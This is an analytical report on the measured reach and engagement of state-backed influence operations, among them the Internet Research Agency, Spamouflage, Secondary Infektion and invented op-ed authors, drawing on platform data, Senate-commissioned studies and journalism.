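Facebook's well-known figure of 126 million people comes from testimony by Colin Stretch, the company's general counsel, quoted in Vote Smart's *The Mueller Report*. Stretch estimated that Facebook served posts from the agency's pages directly to the news feeds of about 29 million people over two years. Some of them shared, liked or followed what they saw, so other people may have come across the posts too, and Facebook's best estimate of the total was 126 million. "Served" means that Facebook placed the post in a feed, so a user who scrolled past it or closed the app before reaching it still counts.

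The other totals count different things:

| Platform and figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 126 million | People who may have had at least one post in their feed over two years | Whether they noticed it |
| Facebook, 76.5 million | Likes, shares, comments and reactions, January 2015 to August 2017 | How many people reacted, and whether they approved |
| Instagram, 20 million | Facebook's estimate of users whom the content reached | How many others saw reposted copies |
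| Instagram, 187 million | Likes and comments, January 2015 to October 2017 | How many came from paid clickers |
| Twitter, 1.4 million | People who engaged with the agency's tweets | Whether they agreed or argued |
| Twitter, 73 million | Engagements with the agency's original tweets | How many came from Russians |
| Twitter, 288 million | Views, over about ten weeks around the election, of tweets by automated accounts that Twitter linked to Russia | How many people saw them |

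The 288 million views were of tweets by bots, not the agency's personas. Twitter counted the agency's 2,752 accounts separately from more than 36,000 bots, which sent 1.4 million tweets during the election, according to a draft of its testimony that eWeek reported. The two groups are easy to confuse because 1.4 million is also the number of people who engaged with the agency's accounts.

Adding these figures together would not give a meaningful total. Someone who used Facebook, Instagram and Twitter may appear in all three platforms' totals, and the published figures don't show the overlap. Views also differ from people, since 288 million views could mean a million users who each saw 288 tweets, or 144 million who each saw two. Engagements have the same problem, because one follower who liked a picture every day for a year would add 365 to the total.

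The figures also cover different audiences and dates. Many of the agency's Twitter accounts posted in Russian for Russians, and one that posed as a Crimean news service had 107,011 followers. In one classification of the accounts by language and politics, the largest group was the 1,280 Russian-language accounts, compared with 630 right-leaning and 233 left-leaning American ones. The agency was busiest on Instagram in 2017, after journalists had begun writing about its work on Facebook and Twitter, so part of the 187 million came too late to affect the 2016 vote.

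Comparing platforms doesn't work either, because the ranking depends on the measure. Facebook's 126 million people reached is more than six times Instagram's 20 million, but Instagram had more than twice as many engagements. Facebook's share button pushes posts into friends' feeds, which raises its count of people reached, and Instagram had no equivalent. DiResta and colleagues therefore think the 20 million is too low, but they also say paid clickers may have inflated Instagram's likes, since a few of the accounts mentioned what looked like an engagement farm.

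People have often repeated Facebook's estimate of 126 million people less cautiously than Stretch, who said that they "may have been exposed". DiResta and colleagues wrote in one place that the agency "reached" that many people and in another that Facebook estimated they had seen the content. In *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016*, Silva, Giovanini and colleagues (2020) applied the number to the agency's paid advertisements, although they also cited Facebook's estimate of 11.4 million for those.

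The agency's estimated reach now serves as a benchmark for AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of 400 people whose work reached an estimated 126 million users on Facebook alone. A forecast that took both figures at face value would overestimate the number of writers, because only about 80 staff worked on the United States, and the number of readers.

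### What the advertisements achieved

Early reports about the agency focused on its Facebook advertisements, partly because Facebook disclosed them first. The agency bought about 3,500 ads between 2015 and 2017, most of them to recruit followers for its pages. Silva and colleagues analysed the 3,286 that contained text and had a recorded click count. Multiplying their per-ad averages by the number of ads gives about 39 million displays, 3.5 million clicks and a cost of roughly $86,000, or about two and a half cents a click.

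The agency's 432 most successful advertisements, 13% of the total, drew about three-quarters of the clicks. In machine-learning models that Silva and colleagues trained, spending was the best predictor of an advertisement's success. They also found that cheerful advertisements did better than angry ones, which fits poorly with the idea that the agency succeeded mainly by making Americans angry.

Of the advertisements with recorded spending, 90% had click rates above the 0.9% average for Facebook advertising across all industries. DiResta and colleagues concluded that the agency knew its audiences and gave them content that resonated. The comparison somewhat overstates the agency's success, because a commercial advertiser usually wants people to leave Facebook and buy something, whereas the agency mostly asked people who had shown an interest in a cause to follow a page about it.

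In the autumn of 2016, the agency made one of its smallest purchases, paying 876 roubles (about $13) for a Facebook advertisement to attract Pennsylvania coal miners who supported Donald Trump to a rally. Facebook displayed the advertisement 1,225 times, and users clicked on it 77 times.

The advertisements' contribution to the unpaid audience is harder to estimate. Brown Power, a page for Hispanic Americans, had 694,633 clicks on its advertisements but only 204,331 followers, so fewer than a third of the clicks can have produced a lasting follower. If that were typical, the agency's advertisements would have supplied about a million followers at most. But the pro-police page Back the Badge had 110,912 followers and only 73,151 clicks, so many of its followers must have come some other way, for instance through friends' shares. Facebook didn't give the Senate the data that would settle this.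 It said that its own recommendation system had promoted the agency's pages but was "not the primary way" that people found them.

The agency relied on Americans to spread its unpaid posts, which followers of its pages shared more than 30 million times. One post by the page South United, in March 2016, drew 986,203 engagements, more than 1% of the total for all 81 pages over nearly three years. DiResta and colleagues call the advertisements a minor factor in the operation as a whole, and these figures support that view unless the advertisements recruited most of the people who shared the posts.

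### Rallies and recruits

The agency's clearest effects on behaviour were in the street. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Facebook found 129 event pages that the agency had created. About 338,300 accounts viewed them, 25,800 marked themselves as interested and 62,500 said they were going, an average of 484 per event. But people can click "going" without attending, and Facebook told the Senate that it didn't know whether any of the events had taken place.

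The agency organised rallies in New York in June and July 2016, in Washington on 9 July, and across Florida on 20 August. Its staff posed as activists who supported the cause but couldn't attend. They bought advertisements, sent press releases to more than 30 news outlets and asked the administrators of large political groups for publicity. For the Florida rallies, they wrote to officials in Trump's campaign, claiming 13 confirmed locations, and a county chair for the campaign suggested two more. The Florida advertisements reached more than 59,000 users, and over 8,300 clicked on them. Prosecutors gave no attendance figure for any of the rallies.

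Attendance would measure the agency's effect better in some cases than in others. In Houston the agency called both the protest and the counter-protest, so if neither group would have come without it, the headcount there also measures its effect.

The agency also organised opposing rallies in New York on 12 November 2016, using one group to support the president-elect and another to oppose him. But New Yorkers had been protesting against the result since the day after the vote. Some people who came to the agency's anti-Trump rally would have attended another one instead, so a headcount would overstate what the agency added. In Florida, too, local groups that already supported Trump agreed to act as coordinators, and they could have held their own rallies.

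Individual recruits are easier to assess. By late August 2016 the agency had a list of more than 100 real Americans its personas had contacted, with their political views and the tasks staff had asked them to do. It paid one person to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to dress as Clinton in a prison uniform. It later sent the second person money to travel from Florida to New York and do it again. In May 2016, three days before Prigozhin turned 55, it arranged for someone to stand outside the White House with a sign wishing a "Dear Boss" a happy 55th birthday.

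None of these people would have done these particular things without the agency, so it clearly affected their behaviour, but the effect was very small. The list records contacts, whether or not they succeeded, and has little more than one American for each member of the translator project. There is also no sign that the recruits changed their politics. The person in the Clinton costume was working for money, and the campaign volunteer who offered signs for the first New York rally already supported Trump.

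DiResta and colleagues found many more attempts, including advertisements for photographers, protest speakers, self-defence teachers and people who wanted to appear in a reality show. Army of Jesus offered free counselling to people with sexual addictions, which DiResta and colleagues thought could be used for blackmail. Those posts drew 5,436 likes and 284 comments, but nobody outside Facebook knows what the comments said or whether anybody got in touch.

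### From engagement to influence

In December 2018 the Senate committee published two outside analyses of the platforms' data, one by DiResta and colleagues and the other by a group that included John Kelly and Philip Howard, specialists in online networks and propaganda. According to Silva and colleagues, both concluded that the agency had reached millions of Americans, tried to harm Clinton and help Trump, and paid particular attention to black Americans.

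DiResta and colleagues wrote that "we can't tell from this data" whether the agency had swung the election. But they treated high engagement as a sign that the agency's messages resonated, and called the spread of its memes, which were still circulating in the communities it had targeted, a success in itself. Facebook had supplied no information on fake likes, so they assumed that engagement there came from real people.

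Much of that engagement had little to do with politics. The 1,777 Facebook posts that mentioned Clinton made up 2.9% of the total and drew 2.3% of the engagement, so they did slightly worse than the average post. DiResta and colleagues put the election-related share of engagement across all platforms at 33%, but their totals of 82 million election-related engagements and 246 million others give 25%. Twitter's volume accounts for most of the difference between election posts and the rest, because the two did about equally well on Facebook and Instagram.

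Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, doubts that the agency changed many votes. In Silva and colleagues' summary, he argues that only 8.4% of its activity concerned the election, and that most of that activity took place among people who had already made up their minds. Research on Twitter gives some support to the second point. In *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign*, Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (2018) classified users by the news sites they linked to and examined who had retweeted the agency's accounts in 2016. Conservatives did most of the retweeting, and the conservative retweeters produced about eight times as many tweets as the liberal ones. The researchers estimated that 11% of the conservative users and 5% of the liberal ones were bots.

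The 8.4% figure is a weaker argument than it looks. Posts about police violence did not mention the election, but by November the agency was using the same accounts and grievances to urge black Americans not to vote. If that worked, the hundreds of earlier posts were part of the effort. The platforms' data do not show whether it worked. The companies left out users' comments and any record of how people came to follow a page, and a black American who did not vote after reading Blacktivist may already have planned not to.

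Silva and colleagues answer Rid by citing Ladislav Bittman, a defector who had worked in disinformation for the Soviet bloc. Bittman said the KGB judged a campaign first by the attention it drew abroad, then by whether the target country changed a policy. Silva and colleagues compare that attention to likes and shares, and suggest that months of posts might do damage that one post could not.

Bittman described a cult of the published word, in which intelligence officers counted what the enemy's press printed and took less interest in whether it had the desired effect. The Internet Research Agency's managers similarly tracked audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and the analysts who studied the agency for the Senate had little other evidence. Later work that matched surveys to Twitter users' feeds is better evidence about persuasion than any of these totals.

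## Platform records of other state operations

The Internet Research Agency's most popular pages drew millions of reactions, so its results are a poor guide to what other governments' fake accounts usually achieved. Since 2018, Twitter and Meta have published data on dozens of other state networks or shared it with outside researchers. Most of these networks drew almost no reaction.

### The pro-American network of 2022

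In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and Meta listed the United States, but neither company named the organisation responsible. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, uses both companies' data to describe almost five years of covert campaigns.

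The operators posed as an Iranian political analyst, an Afghan man and Iraqi activists, among others, and often used computer-generated faces. For one persona, they altered a photograph of a Puerto Rican actor. Ten of the accounts aimed at Central Asia posed as news outlets.

The operators had plenty of material. Output from the Central Asian accounts peaked at almost 200 posts a day around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The operators copied articles from the BBC's Russian service and posted Russian translations of American embassy press releases. Many posts went out in the first second of a minute, at intervals of 15 or 30 minutes, so they were probably automated.

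The average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Likes and retweets come in whole numbers, so at least 51% of the tweets got no likes and at least 98% got no retweets. The true shares were probably higher, because a few popular tweets pull up the average. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Four Telegram channels aimed at Iranians had 1, 4, 48 and 57 subscribers.

Posts on the Central Asian Facebook pages often got fewer than ten likes, and only ten posts got more than 1,000 reactions. But two videos from the invented news outlets got hundreds of thousands of views each. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols. The other, a television clip of an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert, had no political message.

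The network came closest to reaching the press when Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, embedded an Instagram post from Dariche News, one of the invented Iranian outlets, in an article, presumably without intending to help American propaganda. Most of the network's output belongs in Category Two of the Breakout Scale because it appeared on several platforms but did not spread to new communities.

The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data were open about their connection to the US military. This suggests that hiding the sponsor brought little advantage, but the comparison is rough because the open accounts had more time to collect followers. They belonged to a programme that began around 2008, whereas most of the covert accounts started in 2019 or later.

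Discoverer, an Arabic-language Twitter account, could have provided a better test of what a false identity adds to engagement. Until May 2021, its operators presented it as belonging to US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. They then removed the reference to the military, wrote that they were "always in the service of Iraqis and Arabs" and added a computer-generated face. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not publish figures comparing the account's engagement before and after the change.

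### Four other operations

The table compares the pro-American network with four others that differed in sponsor, size and method. Spamouflage, which Google calls DRAGONBRIDGE, is a pro-Chinese network. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, planted forgeries on hundreds of websites. The Iran-linked network ran Turkish-language news sites.

| Operation | Output | Audience | Usual engagement | Furthest breakout |
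|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-American network, removed 2022 | About 300,000 tweets, including those from open accounts | 19% of covert accounts had over 1,000 followers | 0.49 likes per tweet | Two Facebook videos with hundreds of thousands of views |
| Spamouflage | 53,177 YouTube channels that Google closed in 2022 | 58% of those channels had no subscribers | 83% of videos had under 100 views | Retweet by Venezuela's foreign minister |
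| Secondary Infektion | At least 2,500 items, 2014–2020 | Almost none of its own, since most accounts posted once | A few dozen or a few hundred views per article | Jeremy Corbyn's press conference in 2019 |
| PeaceData | Over 700 articles in 2020 | About 14,000 Facebook followers | Fewer than ten reactions to most posts | Reprints on two small activist sites |
| Iran-linked news sites, removed 2023 | 22 Facebook accounts, 21 pages and 7 Instagram accounts | About 11,000 Facebook and 17,000 Instagram followers | No published figure | None known |

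Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) describes Spamouflage as the largest known cross-platform covert influence operation, active on more than 50 platforms, and links it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) lists 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages that Meta removed. About 560,000 accounts followed the pages, but most were probably fakes from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the operation was not trying to influence. The operators seem to have bought the pages ready-made. One page switched abruptly from advertising lingerie in Chinese to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

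Much of the work was careless. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, sometimes with a serial number still attached. Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022* describes garbled audio, poor translations and a video that still contained placeholder text. Most of the videos were spam with no political message, such as clips of animals or food, so their low view counts are a poor measure of how well Chinese propaganda did. Nearly 95% of the blogs that Google closed in December 2022 had ten views or fewer.

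A language model could have corrected the translations, but better writing might not have attracted viewers to the videos. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Google closed more than 57,000 of the network's channels in 2023, and 80% of them had no subscribers. Butler (2024) reported in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* that the network's use of AI was growing but engagement was still low.

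Secondary Infektion was much more careful, which probably limited its audience. In 2019, the DFRLab investigators Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues started with 16 accounts that Facebook had linked to Russia and found related posts on more than 30 platforms (*Operation "Secondary Infektion"*). The operators typically used an account to post one article and then abandoned it. This made the accounts hard to connect but also prevented them from gaining followers.

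The operation's stories were sensational. One was about a plot by opponents of Brexit to assassinate Boris Johnson, supposedly uncovered by Spanish intelligence. Another featured a forged tweet in which the US senator Marco Rubio accused British intelligence of using deepfakes to help the Democrats. The German service of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported the tweet as genuine, although Aleksejeva and colleagues could not tell whether its staff knew it was a forgery. Another story they tracked got 84 shares in Spanish, 52 in German and none in English. The articles drew few comments, and most of those were hostile.

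One German story did much better. It was a racist fabrication that vilified Muslim immigrants, and a local anti-immigrant outlet worked it into a longer article that readers shared more than 3,500 times. The outlet already had readers who were ready to believe the story, while the operators' single-use accounts had no such audience.

*Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) later traced at least 2,500 items from the operation. Almost none of the posts in six years got measurable engagement, according to the Graphika report as quoted in CyberScoop's *Sweeping Russian disinformation effort relied on blog posts, social media*. The operation's one famous success, when Corbyn held up its documents, was therefore one breakout in about 2,500 items, or 0.04%. The rate per story was higher, because the operators posted the same story several times in different languages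 and places.

PeaceData, the front site that hired real freelancers, had little time to grow. Its Facebook following was about one-twentieth of what a single Internet Research Agency account, Black Matters US, had built up by 2016. Appearing in other publications added little. When Citizen Truth posted PeaceData's article about the QAnon conspiracy theory on Facebook, the post received two reactions, one comment and no shares.

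Meta also removed the Iran-linked network before it could build an audience. The people behind it had experience, since Meta had removed a connected network in 2018. According to Nimmo and colleagues at Meta, the new network's sites posed as independent news outlets and published statements by Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, word for word. Like PeaceData, the network apparently used writers who didn't know whom they were working for. Its operators spent about $670 on Facebook advertisements.

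### How a persona reached the diplomats

Until mid-2020, the only replies and shares that Graphika found on Spamouflage's posts came from other Spamouflage accounts. According to Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng in *Spamouflage Breakout*, this changed when the operators began running about a dozen Twitter accounts with more developed personalities alongside hundreds of crude fakes. The operation also made more than 1,400 different videos in the year to January 2021, but the few accounts with developed personalities brought most of the attention.

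The most successful persona was He Jingrun, who appeared to be a young woman interested in geopolitics. The operators had taken her photograph from a Chinese website. They posted Spamouflage's videos along with comments about Hong Kong and Taiwan, and often retweeted Chinese diplomats. They also replied to Taylor Swift and Donald Trump, but neither answered.

From February 2020 Lijian Zhao, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, retweeted He Jingrun five times in three months, and China's ambassador to Iran retweeted her 25 times. Huawei Europe's Twitter account, which had more than five million followers, retweeted a video she had posted. According to CyberScoop, Chinese officials engaged with Spamouflage's content at least 400 times a month between September and November 2020. Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that any of these people knew the accounts were fake.

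In March 2020, He Jingrun posted a video of a parade for Covid medics. The next day, China's ambassador to Panama shared her tweet and added where the parade took place. About ten hours later, the Panamanian news channel TVN Noticias posted the video to its 866,000 followers, in almost the ambassador's words, and tagged both accounts. This probably reached Category Four by Nimmo's definitions, because a mainstream outlet had passed on the operation's content without questioning it. But a Chinese state outlet had also shared the video, so the ambassador might have found it without He Jingrun.

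Crude and developed accounts posted the same videos, but real people shared them only from the developed accounts. This is some of the best evidence in the platform records that a convincing persona helps. However, the operators had not assigned the videos to accounts at random, and He Jingrun's account also differed from the crude ones in praising diplomats and promoting their tweets, which gave them a reason to notice it. Several of the other developed personas had no discernible impact. A YouTube channel that the operators opened for He Jingrun in December 2020, with the same photograph and biography, had only 128 views after two weeks.

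Most of He Jingrun's audience also needed little persuading. A Chinese ambassador who retweeted praise of China already agreed with it, but he could pass it on to people who had never heard of the account. For instance, the Pakistani politician Khurram Nawaz Gandapur, who had 91,000 followers, retweeted her 37 times. Nobody has measured what his followers thought of the posts.

### The distribution across countries

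Twitter's public archive lets researchers compare many governments at once. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers 23 operations with 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets. A few countries produced most of the material. Saudi accounts sent 32 million tweets, more than a quarter of the total, while nine countries, including Spain, Ghana and Bangladesh, together sent less than 0.2%. China had the most accounts, 31,119, but they averaged only about 460 tweets each, compared with about 5,400 for Saudi accounts.

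Iran's operators ran 7,025 accounts and sent 10.4 million tweets. Wang and colleagues measured engagement on tweets in which one state-linked account retweeted, answered, mentioned or quoted another. When Iranian accounts interacted with each other, these tweets averaged 0.16 likes, so at least 84% got none. The researchers calculated averages for 11 countries, and all were below one for likes, retweets and replies.

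These figures cover less than a tenth of Iran's tweets. Tweets that involved ordinary users and news outlets generally had more likes, partly because Twitter credited a fake account that retweeted a newspaper with the newspaper's likes. The averages for fake accounts' interactions with outsiders are therefore certainly too high, and the averages for interactions between fake accounts may be too low to represent the operations as a whole.

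Wang and colleagues also found that some operations got more engagement when they interacted with another government's accounts. Venezuelan accounts got 0.40 likes per tweet when they did this, about ten times as many as when they interacted with one another. The researchers take such gains as evidence that cooperation increased engagement. But at least 60% of those Venezuelan tweets got no likes, and the data do not show whether the likes on the rest came from real people.

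Audience size varied even more than output. In the same quarterly report as the Iran-linked network, Nimmo and colleagues at Meta described two networks in Turkey that supported the governing party. About 1.9 million accounts followed one network's Facebook pages and 1.3 million followed the other's. The Iran-linked pages had 11,000 followers.

The Turkish operators had some advantages. They were addressing people in their own country, and one network ran a dozen news sites that covered sports and entertainment as well as politics. They apparently took over some of their Facebook groups from other people, along with the groups' members. The other network, run by four social media agencies, spent about $667,000 on Facebook advertisements but had fewer page followers than the first, which spent $21,000. The follower counts include any fake accounts, and neither network's figures show how many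 people read the political posts.

### Reach that money can buy

The seven Pentagon-linked news sites that DiResta (2026) identified in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* reached far more people than the 2022 network, without fake accounts to promote them. The sites publish in languages from Arabic to Tagalog and appear to descend from earlier US military outlets. Posts on their main X accounts had more than 67 million views in total.

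Most of those views went to Entorno Diario, which covered Chinese activity in Latin America. Its Spanish-language X account got more than 56 million views from 227 tweets, or about 247,000 per tweet. The English-language version posted similar material and got 2,426 views from 135 tweets, or 18 per tweet. The Spanish account had few followers, and views of its posts fell from hundreds of thousands, or even millions, back to almost none.

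DiResta inferred that somebody had paid to promote the Spanish posts, because she found no botnet and only a few dozen outside accounts that shared the sites' articles. X has no comprehensive archive of advertisements that could confirm this. She also found current Google advertisements for all seven sites. The advertiser was General Dynamics Information Technology, the original contractor for the military's openly acknowledged foreign-language sites. DiResta cautions that this doesn't prove who controls the new sites' content.

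Paid promotion on X evidently achieved the reach that the fake personas of 2022 could not, and it may not have cost much. At the rate Facebook charged the Internet Research Agency, 67 million displays would have cost about $150,000. The two platforms' prices could differ a good deal, and DiResta gives no figure for the actual spending.

The 67 million views measure only potential exposure. Engagement was low for posts with so many views, although the people who reacted appear to have been real, and they were often suspicious. DiResta counted 24 users who asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check Entorno Diario's claims, and one user asked who was paying to advertise the tweet. Across the whole network, she found only one user who correctly identified American government funding.

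The new sites only partly disclose their origins, and they may still use invented people. Two of them carried a vague notice of US government funding that did not mention the military, and their social media profiles had no notice. DiResta could not verify 31 of the 55 authors named on the seven sites, though some may be real people with no other publications. One of the 31, "Aurora Lane", has the same name as a journalist in the film *Passengers*. If these authors are invented, they make the sites look like newsrooms but do not help distribute the articles.

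### Biases in the record

The platforms decided which operations to investigate. Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol (2024), in *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media*, found that between 2018 and 2022 Twitter acted against state-linked networks from 22 countries and Meta against networks from 48. Both companies acted more often against countries with low scores for democracy and freedom. Those governments may run more covert operations, or the companies may look harder for them there, and a list of takedowns can't show which. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory say that research has also concentrated on authoritarian states. The pro-American network is one of the few exceptions, and it had just as much trouble finding an audience.

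The platforms also caught crude accounts sooner than convincing ones. They often removed Spamouflage's accounts within hours, but He Jingrun lasted on Twitter for about a year and returned under a new handle three weeks after her suspension. Any operations that have escaped detection are therefore more likely to have used accounts like hers than the thousands of empty YouTube channels. Secondary Infektion escaped notice for about five years, but the way it hid made a large audience almost impossible. A successful operation missing from the platform records would have to have gained many followers without leaving signs of coordination, and the records can't show how many such operations there have been.

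Removals kept engagement low. Google has closed more than 100,000 Spamouflage accounts in total, and Facebook stopped PeaceData and the Iran-linked network while they were still small. The low figures therefore reflect what operations achieved while companies were looking for them, and operators may do better where companies stop looking. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he laid off the team that investigated misinformation campaigns.

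Fake engagement, by contrast, inflates the figures. The Facebook pages that the pro-American network aimed at Central Asia gained up to several thousand followers in their first weeks, then lost followers between June and August 2021. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory suspect that the operators bought fake followers that Facebook later deleted. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) describes how accounts in state campaigns retweet one another to raise their counts. Correcting for such practices would make most of these operations look even weaker. PeaceData, for example, would lose the 9,600 suspicious likes on a single post.

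The operators' own accounts of their success are even less reliable. In 2022, two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, began running Doppelganger, an operation that imitated the websites of newspapers such as the *Washington Post* and spread links to them through fake accounts. By August 2023, Meta had blocked more than 2,000 of Doppelganger's web domains. Nimmo and colleagues at Meta had seen no real people amplify its accounts or pages, but the companies continued the operation.

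Nimmo and colleagues attribute this persistence to the companies' financial incentives. A firm that runs influence operations for hire has a reason to exaggerate its results and continue work that achieves little, so that its client keeps paying. They suspected that Spamouflage's operators might similarly have been trying to meet a production quota.

The effort put into a forgery is an equally poor predictor of its success. For one Doppelganger article, the operators copied the *Washington Post*'s website design and used the name of its Berlin bureau chief and the timestamp of a genuine interview. The article, based on a fake video in which Ukraine's president admitted to being a CIA puppet, received no engagement on Meta's platforms.

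## Case studies of fake authors and leakers in the real press

While Doppelganger's operators imitated newspapers, other operators sent articles to real publications under invented names, and editors printed them. These personas had so few followers that they would seem complete failures if judged by platform data, but they placed articles in dozens of publications that already had readers.

### A Syrian news site run by Russian military intelligence

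Between 2014 and 2019 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran invented news sites and think tanks. The Senate Intelligence Committee gave researchers Facebook's data on these outlets, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* summarises what the researchers found. One of the sites, Inside Syria Media Center, claimed to gather information on the ground in Syria, but its purpose was to support President Bashar al-Assad and discredit Western governments and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation.

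The site's Facebook page published 5,367 posts, which averaged 0.1 likes each, or roughly 540 in total. Its Twitter account had more than 19,000 followers, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those followers were real people, bots or purchased accounts, according to CyberScoop's *Russia's GRU propped up fake media personas*.

The articles spread much further than the posts. Six invented authors reposted them on other sites, and the Stanford Internet Observatory counted 142 domains that carried them. A single article could appear on many alternative news sites within days. Other accounts could then post those copies to Facebook and Reddit, where readers saw a link to an independent site instead of an unknown Syrian one. The KGB had similarly used friendly newspapers to disguise the source of its AIDS story.

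The count of 142 gives equal weight to popular sites and neglected blogs, so it doesn't measure how many people read the articles. Some of the GRU's placements may have mattered because of who read them. The NBene Group, another think tank the GRU invented, published an article on Russia's annexation of Crimea that an American military law journal later cited.

The GRU also spent almost nothing on advertising, which puzzled the Stanford researchers. They suggested that the officers may have been busy with other tasks, misunderstood social media or been incompetent. The GRU's social media tactics seldom worked, and the successes usually depended on other people's publications.

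### Alice Donovan's pitches

*Go Ask Alice*, from the left-wing American political magazine CounterPunch, is the fullest account of how one persona approached editors. On 30 November 2017 a *Washington Post* reporter phoned the magazine's editors to ask about Alice Donovan, an occasional contributor whom the FBI suspected of being a Russian invention. The editors then searched their email for what she had sent them.

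The first message, in February 2016, came from a self-described "beginner freelance journalist" and offered an article attacking Turkey's president. The editors turned it down. By October 2017 they had received about 13 articles under Donovan's name and printed five: three on Syria, one on Venezuela and one on ransomware attacks on hospital records. The emails followed the magazine's guidelines, and nobody asked for payment.

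The same editors had rejected dozens of articles from Sophie Mangal, one of Inside Syria Media Center's six authors, largely because the prose was awkward. CounterPunch's *Ghosts in the Propaganda Machine* (2018) pointed out that this was odd for someone who had supposedly attended a leading American journalism school. But in May 2017 the editors accepted an article from Donovan that matched, word for word, one Mangal had published the same day.

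The editors don't mention whether Mangal had offered them that article too, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two names. But the quality of the writing did affect the GRU's chances of publication. It lost dozens of placements at this one magazine because of bad English, which a language model would have fixed.

Donovan's operators got good English more easily, by copying it from other publications. One article opened with three paragraphs from *The Guardian*. Another took its beginning from a British website and its ending from *The National Interest*, an American foreign-policy magazine. The editors could have caught one case of plagiarism by following a link in the article, but they had published more than 5,000 other pieces between Donovan's first article and her second.

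Other sites were easier to get into. WeAreChange, an activist site, ran more than 20 of Donovan's pieces and tried to pay her for some of them, but she always avoided the subject. Popular Resistance ran one, and three years later it reprinted PeaceData's articles. CounterPunch eventually found 28 different Donovan stories on more than a dozen sites. Donovan's Twitter account had 49 followers, many of them bots.

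The operators also used an article to make a failed campaign look like a success. On 9 June 2016 WeAreChange published a Donovan piece claiming that hundreds of black Americans had joined a movement called #BlacksAgainstHillary. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) found 39 Twitter posts using the hashtag over the previous four days, almost all from accounts that had tweeted only once. One real activist, Jonathan Newton, did use the campaign's image as his Facebook profile picture, but he denied writing the anti-Clinton post that the article attributed to him.

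Donovan's most widely published story appeared on six sites in six days in May 2017. It summarised a report by the news agency Agence France-Presse that American-led air strikes had killed a record number of civilians in Syria. Readers could have learned the same facts from ordinary newspapers, so the invented author may have added very little to what they knew.

### Nineteen opinion writers

In 2020 The Daily Beast exposed a larger group of 19 invented authors who had placed more than 90 opinion articles in 46 publications in about a year. They praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a tougher line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. Neither The Daily Beast nor Twitter identified who ran the personas, so the sponsor is unproven.

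The operators gave each author a background in case an editor looked. "Raphael Badani", a columnist for the conservative American site Newsmax, had a LinkedIn profile that listed two Washington universities, and his photographs were of a real San Diego businessman. The operators had flipped the stolen photographs to make the originals harder to find with a reverse image search. They used computer-generated faces for some other authors. In February 2020 they registered two websites, The Arab Eye and Persia Now, where most of the personas published work.

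None of the Twitter accounts had more than a few dozen followers, but the articles appeared in the *Washington Examiner*, *The Jerusalem Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, which already had large readerships. Real politicians and activists then recommended a few of the articles. Ryan Fournier, a co-founder of Students for Trump, promoted one about Qatar to nearly a million followers, and the French senator Nathalie Goulet praised one about Facebook.

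One publication, *International Policy Digest*, did catch on, and in September 2019 it removed an article about Qatar after readers criticised its sourcing. A few days later another persona placed a similar article in *Asia Times*, and by November a third was writing for *International Policy Digest*. An editor's suspicion did the operators very little harm, because each editor decided alone and the operators had plenty of other names to use.

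The publications' reactions after the exposure suggest how much the false names had mattered. The *Washington Examiner* removed its article and explained why, while Newsmax, *The Jerusalem Post* and *The National Interest* deleted theirs without comment. Editors at those outlets would presumably have refused the articles if they had known the authors were fake. The British site Spiked kept its two articles and added a warning. *Human Events*, an American conservative magazine, also kept its article and wrote that it still agreed with the thesis. Its editors might well have printed the same argument by a real author, and its readers probably needed little convincing.

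### Tweets quoted as public opinion

The Internet Research Agency got into the news without pitching stories, because reporters went to Twitter for quotations. For *The Twitter Exploit* (2018), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison searched 33 news outlets from January 2015 to September 2017 for the agency's 100 most retweeted accounts. They found 116 articles in 32 of the outlets.

That is a high share of outlets but a small number of articles, roughly one per outlet every nine months. One of the 32 was Russia's own RT, which published seven of the articles. *HuffPost* published 16 and the *Daily Caller*, a conservative site, published 15, while *The New York Times*, NPR and *Time* published one each.

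Reporters used the agency's tweets as opinion in 64% of the articles, and only 5% of the tweets contained misinformation. NPR's August 2016 article, about Twitter users' annoyance that Bernie Sanders had bought a beach house, quoted three users, including the agency persona "Jenn Abrams". *The Wolves in Sheep's Clothing*, a later and more detailed study by Lukito, Suk and colleagues, found that reporters had quoted most of the agency's tweets as the views of everyday people, grouping them with other tweets to represent public sentiment.

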